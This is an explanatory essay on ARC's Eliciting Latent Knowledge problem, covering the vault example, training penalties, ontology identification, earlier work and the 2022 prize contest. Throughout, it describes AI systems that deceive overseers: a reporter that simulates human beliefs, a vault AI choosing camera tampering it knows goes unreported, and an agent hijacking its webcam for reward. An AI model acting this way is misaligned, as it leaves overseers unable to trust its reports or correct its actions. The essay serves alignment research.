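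The baseline strategy is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault for a while and produces clips that people can follow. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everybody notices. People label the clips, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The builder hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly about cleverer plans. This hope is reasonable because the predictor must already have computed what happens to the diamond to forecast the video, and the reporter's easiest way to answer might be to use that result.

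A direct translator is a reporter that looks up the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point (x, y, z), while a human thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the human's options covers that point.

A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It works out what a human who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

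Suppose training uses 10,000 clips, each with the question "Is the diamond in the room?", and people label all of them correctly. Both reporters give the right answer a probability of 99% every time. With the usual logarithmic loss, each clip adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005, to the loss, so each reporter has a total loss of about 100.5. A stronger AI later proposes 100 thefts with tampering that no human could detect. The two reporters give opposite answers about these thefts, but the training data contained no such clips, so the loss could not favour either reporter.

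Suppose that one of the 10,000 labels is wrong because the raters missed a theft and answered "yes". The direct translator gave "yes" a probability of only 1%, so its loss on that label is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The human simulator predicted the mistake, so its loss is 0.01 as usual.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, all labels correct | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| Total loss, one label wrong | 105.1 | 100.5 |
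| Answer on the 100 undetectable thefts | "No" every time | "Yes" every time |

Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, last edited in 2016, gives an earlier account in which labelling errors play a large part. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. One day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the object is a scarf. Explaining that label takes a model of the labeller and her surroundings, because no fact about strawberries accounts for it. An AI that understands the whole chain of causes leading to the button will therefore predict the labels best by modelling the person, or even the force on the button, rather than the strawberry.

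Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside because they see several ways to reduce them. Developers could penalise the reporter only when a human is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, then drop the doubtful clips. They could also recheck the few clips that most influence the reporter. A reporter that needs a billion clips would require an error rate of around one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be achievable with enough care.

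Their stronger reason is that even perfect labels leave the two reporters tied. A training method that broke the tie in favour of the direct translator would probably also tolerate some mistakes. In the example above, an extra penalty of more than 4.6 on the simulator would outweigh the wrong label. It therefore makes sense to work on the tie first, although nobody can say how accurate the labels need to be until someone finds such a method.

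### Labels from the person who operated the vault

To break the tie with data, the builder needs clips that fool the observers even though somebody still knows what really happened. So a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the clip.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. An observer who checks three flaws at random will check the exploited one only 3% of the time, so a reporter that simulates the observer will be wrong about 97% of these clips. The direct translator is wrong only if the trick fools the predictor too.

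The breaker answers with a more diligent simulator, which still uses human concepts but checks all 100 flaws, or as many as its computing power allows. The operator found flaw 9 using ordinary human knowledge, so this reporter can find it too. It fails to detect a trick only when the predictor has also missed it, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so the two reporters score equally well again. But an AI that understands transistors better than people do might corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. A reporter that uses only human concepts would not report a theft hidden this way, however diligent it was.

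The builder might hope that the reporter has at least learned that the operator always knows what happened. But no human operator would have used the transistor trick on purpose, so a reporter that predicts the operator's answers may model an operator who stumbled on the trick by accident and is as surprised as the observers. Christiano and colleagues admit that this isn't the most likely explanation of such a clip, but the most likely one may be worse. For instance, someone may have assassinated the operator, and a more intelligent AI may now be making the decisions.

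### Teaching people what the AI knows

The transistor trick relies on a gap in human knowledge, which the builder now tries to close by having AI assistants help people run experiments, form hypotheses and learn new physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate, amplification or something similar has produced honest and capable assistants. Once people know the new physics, the operator can use it to stage harder thefts, which a reporter limited to the old human concepts will get wrong.

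The breaker now objects that scientists may need more effort than gradient descent to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent makes any change to a model that improves its predictions, whether or not anybody could understand it, while scientists make changes that they understand. The report gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take far fewer resources than training a system that can also break down and explain why each protein folds as it does.

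Suppose it costs $100 million to train the vault's AI and $10 billion to teach people everything it knows. A competitive strategy can cost only a little more than $100 million, so people cannot learn everything the AI knows. The bad reporter now reasons as well as it can with the best concepts people could acquire within the budget. All its answers in training are right as far as people and their assistants can tell, but it still fails to report tampering that depends on the knowledge they could not afford.

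This is the same inaccessible information that was already a problem for amplification and debate, and finding it again with a differently designed strategy suggests a real difficulty. It is also the least detailed counterexample of the series, described only as looking plausible on the surface. A builder could win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But Christiano and colleagues don't see how a builder would show that, or how to catch out a breaker who says "no" whenever the builder suggests a way for people to learn some fact, so the worst-case standard makes the round easy for the breaker.

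### Adopting the AI's model

If gradient descent is a more efficient way to gain knowledge than science, people could use it to improve their beliefs, as in imitative generalization. A person who adopted these improved beliefs, with help from AI assistants, could operate the vault using the best knowledge obtainable with the available resources. Their labels would then reveal the flaw in the reporter that had survived the previous round.

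The builder hopes that this will add facts about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best-predicting model contains neither concept. It could also keep the words but change their meanings, which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. This ontology mismatch is the difficulty in Christiano's repaired failure story, in which a person could predict the video without knowing whether a robbery had happened.

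The builder can still reply that having a strange model is better than having to discover it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens simulating our universe and handing us the program. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules on its own, but people who had the program could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to familiar things. They might find the right correspondence within a few years, and it might be obvious once somebody hit on it.

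But the builder has to describe how people would recognise the right answer, for any model that the breaker might propose, and turn that description into a loss function. Until the builder does this, people are labelling clips of a world that they only partly understand, and training can again produce a simulator of those people.

### Ontology identification

People now have a model that predicts extremely well and want to use it to answer questions about diamonds, but more than one way of reading the model gives answers that look right. This problem no longer depends on who labels the clips or how they learned what they know. Christiano and colleagues call it ontology identification, which they define as the special case of ELK where the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. One can state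 the problem without mentioning any training strategy, and neither the baseline nor any of the three attempts at better data solves it.

Christiano came to ontology identification because he had been worried that gradient descent would produce an AI that competently pursues its own goals. Imitative generalization was a way to learn what such an AI knows without training the AI itself, and ontology identification was the most obvious remaining obstacle. He and his coauthors left for later the problem of models that run their own learning or planning processes internally. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining ELK problem.

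The ELK report gives a worked example of mismatched concepts, which Christiano's earlier story lacked. The example uses the Game of Life, a grid in which a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally, while the AI's model of the world contains only cells. The direct translator looks for the pattern of cells that makes up each object. The human simulator adds up the live cells in each block and works out which objects a person would infer from the totals.

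The diagonal mover is called a glider in the Game of Life. A "boat" also has five live cells, but it never moves. Suppose people in this world have never heard of boats and assume that a steady total of five live cells always means a glider. If the AI has worked out from earlier events that the five cells form a boat, the direct translator reports that there is no glider, and the human simulator reports that there is one. Both reporters are now defined precisely enough to program. The example is less useful for showing how strange an AI's concepts could be, because cells are easy for people to understand.

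A direct translator does not have to explain the AI's concepts. Suppose the AI represents a chair as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the same chair they sat in a minute ago. The translator should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, but not if somebody has swapped it for a lookalike.

The right answer is less clear when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. The AI might reasonably say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use miasma to explain. But it should not say so if someone had poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues would not accept miasma as a counterexample, because the concept is too vague for an answer to be clearly wrong.

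### The mismatches they fear most

The standard example of a mismatch is that an AI might think in terms of atoms, or of vibrating strings, where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find the example useful but don't expect it to happen. If it did, scientists would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with what gradient descent learns, and the right translation would probably be fairly easy to pick out.

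An AI might instead use concepts at a higher level than ours. It could predict long-term social change from alien principles about how ideas spread, without modeling what any individual believes or wants. It would still be good at predicting what individuals say, which is enough to build a human simulator.

They are by far most worried about messy mismatches, in which the AI's thinking is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may contain no abstractions that people would recognise. The AI could mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a mass of correlations. They point to large language models, in which people can recognise some of the computations but not many others. In their view, such models might mostly use human concepts, or might become harder to understand as they surpass people. They offer no worked example of a messy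 concept, and perhaps nobody could, because people lack the words for it. A builder would therefore find this mismatch the hardest to challenge by asking for details.

More recent theory helps clarify when concepts must match. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different hidden quantities. Each hidden quantity must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice has a guarantee that Bob's quantity determines hers, whatever quantity he uses, if and only if she could work out hers from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

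Temperature is their standard example. Two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so Alice can learn it from either chunk. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. Anything Bob uses to explain the connection between the chunks must also contain the temperature. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden quantity, so Alice's quantity is guaranteed to be contained in his only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

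This fills part of a gap in the ELK report, which had no general account of why a correct translation should exist. It does not explain how to make training find that translation rather than the human simulator. It also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observations, but ARC noted in the discussion of its report that human predictions are almost never nearly as good as the predictor's.

The theorem's main condition also fails in the vault cases that matter. If the camera would show a diamond either way, you can't tell from the picture alone whether the diamond is there. Wentworth and Lorell allow the condition to hold approximately, but they measure the error as an average, which can hide rare disasters. If the diamond is missing from one in every 10,000 scenes that appear to show it, the average uncertainty left after looking at the screen is only about 0.0015 bits.

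They also collect evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to represent many human concepts, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks. They conclude that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent. This suggests severe mismatches are unlikely, but the breaker only needs one to be possible.

### The objection that nobody thinks in Bayes nets

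The test case in all of these rounds assumes that the AI and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. After the report was published, one reader pointed out that ARC had defended this simplification for AIs but not for people, even though much of the argument is about concepts in a human's Bayes net. ARC's researchers replied that the same worst-case defence applies to people.

The reader answered that a solution for people who reason with Bayes nets might still fail for real humans. ARC's researchers agreed. Bayes nets were only the breaker's choice of test case, and if a strategy succeeded there, the breaker would next test it on messier kinds of reasoner. Christiano and colleagues say that the builder may also rely on a property of human learning that Bayes nets leave out, and demand a test case that includes it. They had tried other simple kinds of reasoner, such as one that makes deductions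 in formal logic, and found that similar counterexamples defeated the same strategies.

The reply is convincing for as long as strategies keep failing, but it would offer much less reassurance about a strategy that succeeded.

### Older versions of the problem

Christiano and colleagues at ARC wrote that many researchers had identified similar problems as central to alignment over the previous ten years. They described their main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important.

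The earliest account they know of comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagined an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is unclear what the agent should aim for. De Blanc proposed looking for a translation between the old and new models that lets each simulate the other and makes their predicted observations agree. He tested this on an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it thought had four positions, and that then learned there were five. The best result from ten runs of a simple search put the goal at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as it should.

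The ELK counterexample breaks this proposal too. If someone rigs the sensors so that a robbed vault looks exactly like a safe one, the translation that scores best on de Blanc's measure matches the robbed vault with the safe one, because the two models then predict the same observations. De Blanc had offered the method as an ad hoc first attempt, not as a solution for the worst case. When a commenter suggested a more abstract way to compare human and AI states, ARC raised much the same objection and credited it to *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier paper from Yudkowsky's institute.

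The diamond example also has a predecessor in *Diamond maximizer*, where Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent with vast computing power that would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. A companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, goes through several designs and how each would be expected to fail, much as a builder and a breaker would.

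In one design, an agent meant to make diamonds considers every program that could predict what its webcam will show. One of those programs may contain a model of the world that includes every atom, but nobody has a general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds fails because it can take over the webcam to produce them. Another design considers only universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics, and it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

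Christiano had also written about the human simulator before the ELK report. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he considered the possibility that the simplest way to translate between an AI's world model and a human's is to generate a video from the AI's model and use the human's model to interpret it.

The game's main contribution was to show why better-informed labellers, or labellers who have adopted the AI's own model, are not enough to solve the problem, as a builder might have expected them to be. It also showed that the problem does not depend on labelling errors, since the two reporters remain tied even when there are no mistakes. Yudkowsky had already noticed that several concepts can fit the same examples, but he put most weight on the advantage that mistakes give to a model of the labeller.

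Christiano and colleagues also narrowed the target. Arbital discusses whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14 as carbon, while the ELK report requires only honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A later reviewer of ARC's announcement thought most readers underestimated how old the problem was, praised the authors' "excellent packaging" of it, and noted that it was still unsolved.

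## Eliciting latent knowledge: penalties meant to favour honest answers

Better labels left the direct translator and the human simulator tied, so the builder next tries to break the tie inside the training process. Developers add a penalty to the loss and look for the reporter r that minimises

E(r) + λ × C(r),

where E(r) is the reporter's error on the training questions, C(r) is the penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. The builder wants a penalty that is larger for the human simulator. If the labels are perfect, both reporters have the same error, so the one with the lower penalty wins however small λ is.

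Christiano and colleagues thought that training had to take account of more than the reporter's answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. They proved that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Training may instead produce an AI that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept. A feedback-based strategy could still produce an honest AI by luck, or even most of the time. The theorem also doesn't rule out penalties on how a reporter works internally, and Christiano and colleagues try five of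 them in the ELK report.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to model everything a person knows about the world, including how the facts relate to one another, while the direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. In the report's pseudocode, the penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

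The builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator would then have to define only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need the whole human model. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would help, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human's Bayes net, but the translator's may keep growing. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. A predictor that represents the room as solid bodies needs little translation, one that represents it as molecules needs more, and one that represents it as atoms or fields needs still more.

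Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulator always needs 10 million parameters, while the translator needs one for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor's Bayes net. For simplicity, let the penalty be the number of parameters.

| Nodes in the predictor's net | Simulator's penalty | Translator's penalty | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1 million | Translator |
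| 10 billion | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | 1 billion | Simulator |

A translator for a single question might need only one parameter for every 100,000 nodes. The preference would then flip from the translator to the simulator at 1 trillion nodes instead of 10 billion, so narrowing the question delays the failure without preventing it. Labelling mistakes make the flip happen at a smaller size. In the earlier example, one wrong label added about 4.6 to the translator's loss. If λ is one millionth, the penalty outweighs that mistake only while the simulator has at least 4.6 million more parameters than the translator. For the original translator, the flip then comes at about 5.4 billion nodes instead of 10 billion.

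Christiano had set out the core of this counterexample in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. There, the extra complexity of an honest answer comes from the map between the AI's model of the world and the human one. But he called the whole argument "kind of shaky". Such a map also reveals a lot about the human model, so it might save as much complexity in the human model as it adds. He thought somebody should work through specific examples to confirm that the problem was real.

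### The Game of Life

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, describes an early version of one such example. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of ten million by ten million cells, once every 100 million steps. They recognise still life (patterns that don't change), soup (patterns that change unpredictably) and gliders. To protect an important glider, they build thick walls of still life around it. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so that it looks like still life from outside, and uses it to reach the glider. The translator would report soup in the wall, while the simulator would report that the wall is intact.

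The ELK report uses smaller blocks and seven kinds of object, which lets it compare the two reporters' complexity. People know a short list of rules. For example, on 2% of steps an "active" region sends out a small object that moves diagonally. The translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells. A glider fits in a 3-by-3 square, so nine yes-or-no values describe it. An object that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square may need a million values, although people could still describe it as something that moves diagonally. If the objects are large enough, the translator is more complex than the simulator.

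The example supports the counterexample better than the story about layers of physics does. Christiano and colleagues concede that the story is not very realistic and that the layers could not go on indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. The example still assumes that the rules for large objects grow more slowly than the objects do. But that assumption could be true, and under the rules of the game that is enough to refute a penalty on complexity alone.

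### Computation time

The simulator has to do inference in the human's Bayes net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The builder therefore penalises the time a reporter takes to answer.

The translator's advantage from reusing the predictor's results may increase as AI gets bigger. The same objection seems at first to apply here, since a translator that consults even a small share of the nodes in a 10-trillion-node predictor has a lot of work to do. But the simulator's workload may grow as well. The version that survived the earlier rounds does the best reasoning it can with the computation available, and harder questions call for more computation.

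The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough to matter. Problems that are too hard for any simulator, such as recovering the text of a well-encrypted message, give the translator no advantage because the predictor can't solve them either. The builder needs questions that the predictor has already answered and that the simulator can't answer without much computation. Reusing the predictor's work must also save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could take.

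Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. They would also settle for a fastest reporter that was not itself honest but contained a direct translator as one of its parts. They thought the hardest part of the problem would then be over, because someone would have found a task for which translation is useful.

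Their appendix argues that the Game of Life could defeat this penalty too. The time the translator needs to find a large object grows in proportion to the object's number of cells, while people are assumed to see large objects more coarsely. However, the simulator in the appendix goes through every possible history of the objects and discards those that don't fit what people saw. If there are 20 objects and each could be in 1,000 places, there are 10⁶⁰ possible arrangements at a single moment. That number doesn't grow with the size of the objects, so the simulator is still faster than the translator once the objects are large enough, but they might have to be impossibly large. A cleverer simulator wouldn't check every arrangement, but the two sides disagree about how much time it could save.

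*Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that the builder's hope fails when translation competes with other shortcuts. If the time penalty is strong enough, training will produce a lookup table of memorised answers. With 10,000 training clips, the table answers every training question almost instantly but is useless for new clips. The builder therefore has to penalise complexity as well, which brings back the problem with large predictors. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* sets out the optimistic claim that reusing the predictor's work should always be penalised less than reasoning in a separate human model, then objects that this depends on exactly what the penalty counts. Neither objection shows that every possible dataset would fail.

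### Late steps and the robber

The simulator relies on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use earlier results. The builder now lets a reporter choose which of the predictor's results to use and penalises it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all the predictor's work without penalty.

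The pseudocode does this more simply. The predictor generates each forecast from a list of random numbers, and the reporter receives that list instead of the finished results. The reporter has to recompute anything else it needs, which takes longest for the latest results.

Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events, using 1 unit of computation per minute. A robber takes the diamond at minute 10 and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. At minute 50 the screen rips, and anyone watching can see that the diamond has been stolen. Both reporters correctly answer that the diamond is gone, but the translator uses 10 units because it can stop at the theft, while the simulator uses 50 because it has to find out whether a person would notice.

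To limit computation, a reporter should stop as soon as it has enough evidence for its answer, perhaps from a rough, fast simulation. An honest reporter answers "yes" once it has good evidence that the diamond is there. A bad reporter does the same, but it also answers "yes" once it has good evidence that a person will believe the diamond is there. People judge the training clips correctly, so this extra rule never causes a mistake in training, and training can favour it if it saves time on some of those clips.

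A more careful robber tampers with the camera at minute 5 so that it will always show the diamond in place. He will steal the diamond at minute 20, but only if he is sure that nobody will ever find out. At minute 5 the predictor can already predict that no human will believe the diamond is missing, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. The bad reporter therefore answers "yes" with a penalty of 5, while the translator has to keep going until minute 20, when the robber takes the diamond.

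In the ripped screen story, the predictor learns the truth before it learns what people will believe, while in the careful robber story it learns what people will believe first. The vault's AI could itself choose the careful robber's kind of tampering, because the bad reporter would approve it.

This refutes the penalty as the builder stated it. A builder could try to exclude from training every clip in which the bad rule saves time, but would first need a way to recognise them all. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also described a counterexample with "identical structure" against contestants' proposals that let the reporter choose which of the predictor's results to read. The underlying difficulty is that it may be easier to predict what people will believe than what is true. Because this can be stated without mentioning any penalty, it has a better claim to be a hard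 problem than a flaw in one formula would have.

### Many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. If those nodes represented something else, its answers would be gibberish. The simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way.

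The builder therefore adds a penalty, such as the natural logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. If the simulator works with a million predictors and the translator with one, the simulator's penalty is about 13.8 and the translator's is 0.

Nobody can count the predictors directly, so the algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that would still work with the reporter. A reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted video. Leaving aside small inconsistencies in the answers, the penalty is

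K(predictor) − K(simplest alternative) + K(reporter),

where K measures complexity. Only the real predictor, or something equally complex, will work with the translator, so the first two terms cancel and the translator pays only for itself. The simulator works with a trivial predictor, so it pays for nearly all of the real predictor's complexity as well as its own.

The justification is that a translator's parameters define how to answer questions and also reveal a lot about how the predictor works. Christiano had tried a similar idea in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, where the complexity of honest answering would "pay for itself" by narrowing down the possible models of a human. A collaborator then worked on the proposal with him and wrote *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identifies numerous problems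 with it and ways to patch some of them. So before the ELK report appeared, someone other than the proposer was already acting as breaker, though in direct collaboration with him.

In the last row of the table above, the predictor has 1 trillion nodes and the translator needs 1 billion parameters. If every node has its own parameter, the simulator's penalty rises from 10 million to just over 1 trillion, so the penalty favours the translator.

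The breaker can build a simulator that stores a copy of the predictor. Before answering, the simulator spot-checks the real predictor against the copy and outputs nonsense if they differ. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty for working with many. It is still penalised for storing the copy, and that penalty is large if the predictor is complicated.

But a predictor can have a huge number of nodes and still be easy to describe. The rules of the Game of Life are the same however many cells the grid has. If 1 trillion nodes all follow rules that fit into 1 million parameters, a simulator with a stored copy needs only 11 million parameters, against the translator's 1 billion. Under the formula above, the ordinary simulator would also count as 11 million parameters, so it doesn't need the spot check.

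A builder could object that no realistic predictor is that simple. Besides the laws of physics, a realistic one has to know what kinds of things exist at the start, including people and their psychology. Christiano and colleagues reply that both reporters contain a description of how humans answer questions, so both help equally to describe that part of the predictor, and the simulator keeps its advantage on everything else. They say this isn't completely settled.

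The algorithm also has a more practical weakness, which is that a reporter could lower its penalty by making simpler alternatives hard to find. To prevent this, developers would need to measure how much the reporter helps to describe each step of the predictor's training, not just the final result. The penalty fails for predictors with short descriptions, but Christiano and colleagues still saw significant promise in it when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they thought was probably the typical case.

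### Inconsistent answers

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers about different scenes. Tampering might occur in two almost identical scenes but be visible to a person in only one. If the reporter mentions the visible tampering but denies the hidden tampering, it is probably simulating a human.

Correlations can reveal the simulator more subtly. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and a harmless-looking pattern of memory access, X, is the first step in corrupting the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% probability, while a person who doesn't understand X gives it 1%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of really stopping the robber.

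The predicted video therefore shows the diamond looking safe in about 50% of cases with X. The simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. That person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both together in well under 1% of cases, because a person who has one explanation doesn't need the other. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases, so they are negatively correlated. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without this negative correlation.

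A real vault might be able to do only one of the two things at a time. Honest answers would then be negatively correlated too, but less strongly than the simulator's. To apply the penalty, developers ask the reporter about many predicted scenes, count how often each combination of answers occurs, and have people judge how plausible the pattern is.

The appeal for the builder is that a reporter answering one question has no information about which of the exponentially many other scenes its answer has to agree with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory that a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two provers separately than by questioning one, because neither prover has access to the other's questions. Telling the truth might similarly be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

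To win, the breaker needs a false story that passes the checks and a fast way to find it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People seem to need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

They also sketch how a reporter could cheat. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that would reveal it, and adjust the answers to offset those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the video. In the example with X, it would report tampering and a successful defence together more often. It could even overcorrect and appear more consistent than the translator.

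Working out which correlations to adjust is the computationally demanding step, because it depends on where the human is wrong about what will happen. Running the whole predictor many times to find these errors would use up the time the simulator saves. The breaker therefore supposes that a model only slightly better than the human's can reveal many of them with little computation. If the human's net has N nodes, this model might have 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Even if the translator needs only one in every million of the predictor's nodes, it uses 10⁶N of them, while running the intermediate model 1,000 times would take only 2,000N node evaluations.

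The breaker has only cast doubt on this penalty. Christiano and colleagues describe the argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight". They say that one would have to write out the checks and the cheating method in full to be sure that the cheating works, and they don't do this. They think it quite possible that some consistency check gives the translator a large speed advantage.

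### What remained unbroken

The penalties on complexity and on relying on late steps therefore failed as the builder first proposed them, and the penalty on working with many predictors failed for predictors that are simple to describe. Penalising computation time and checking consistency might still work, especially together, because checks across many scenes could supply the hard questions that a time penalty needs.

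Christiano and colleagues also listed three more complicated ideas that had no clear counterexample. In one, the bad reporter in the robber story probably has to contain something like a direct translator for ordinary cases, along with a shortcut that goes wrong. The builder could use imitative generalization to find the translator and the shortcut as separate pieces, then discard the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to force bad reporters into this form.

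Another idea is to describe a concept by a few facts and let consistency determine the rest. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, a reporter might specify only that diamond is a rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle. Training would then look for an arrangement that fits. This could make the translator much simpler, but only if the description also rules out the human simulator, and nobody knew whether a simple description could do that.

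Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. The translator's answers might follow this pattern because two parts of the predictor are directly connected, while the simulator's would follow it because the simulator searches for stories that people find consistent. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good definition of a "reason" in this sense. The Alignment Research Center later returned to the Game of Life to try this approach on gliders.

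"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes that, if a powerful AI arrived with little warning, developers could train many reporters with different penalties and reject any plan if even one reporter indicated tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely do so by repeating what a human would believe, so even a single report of tampering deserves attention. This would stop working if training rewarded reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with one another. It also requires at least one reporter to detect the tampering.

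Christiano and colleagues first thought the "hard core" of ELK was finding any loss function that favours the translator over the simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem. They were no longer sure that ELK contained a fundamental difficulty, rather than "a slew of technical difficulties" with particular approaches. If it did, they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured it, and they thought finding one would be major progress.

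Each counterexample needs a somewhat different world, which makes it harder to claim that the game finds hard problems. To defeat the complexity penalty, the breaker needs a very large predictor. To defeat the penalty on working with many predictors, the breaker needs a predictor with a short description. The robber story requires that people's beliefs are sometimes easier to predict than the truth, and the attack on consistency checks needs an intermediate model that takes little compute. A builder who combines the penalties can demand a single world with all of these features. The Game of Life provides the first two, but the report has no worked example with all of them.

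The breaker nevertheless responds to complexity penalties, computation-time penalties and consistency checks in the same way, by keeping the human the same and making the predictor bigger. The penalty for giving convincing answers then stays the same, while the penalty for giving honest ones grows. This could be the beginning of a hard problem, because the same move applies to very different penalties and doesn't depend on their details. But it would defeat every penalty of this kind only if the translator's penalty grows faster than the simulator's when the questions are hard, and the report left that open.

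The admission also counts in the game's favour in one respect. Several rounds of play made Christiano and colleagues less certain that this problem was fundamental, even though a breaker who can always say "no" might be expected to make every problem look harder. After those rounds, they could identify the particular assumptions that a better builder should attack next, which they could not do when they had only the tie between two reporters.

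## The 2022 prize contest and attempts to teach the method

In January 2022, a few weeks after the ELK report came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money to anyone who could get around its counterexamples. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a difficult world, most of them from the report's own rounds. For example, the predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, and it can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes the truth. Entrants had to propose a training strategy that would work in a world with all nine features, or argue that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. The builder therefore had to show that no single world could make every penalty fail.

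ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that would force the breaker to say something new about the test case, even if the breaker could then defeat it easily. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Prizes between these amounts were for promising ideas that ARC already knew and for proposals that came with new counterexamples. Entrants could email a rough outline and get feedback, and ARC invited "dumb questions" about the rules. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and ARC also hoped to find researchers to hire.

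Anyone could enter, so the contest is the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can play the builder-breaker game. In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in February. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

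About one proposal in six won a prize, but nobody won $50,000. Under the contest rules, this means ARC found no entry that was both new to it and either promising enough or hard enough to break. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

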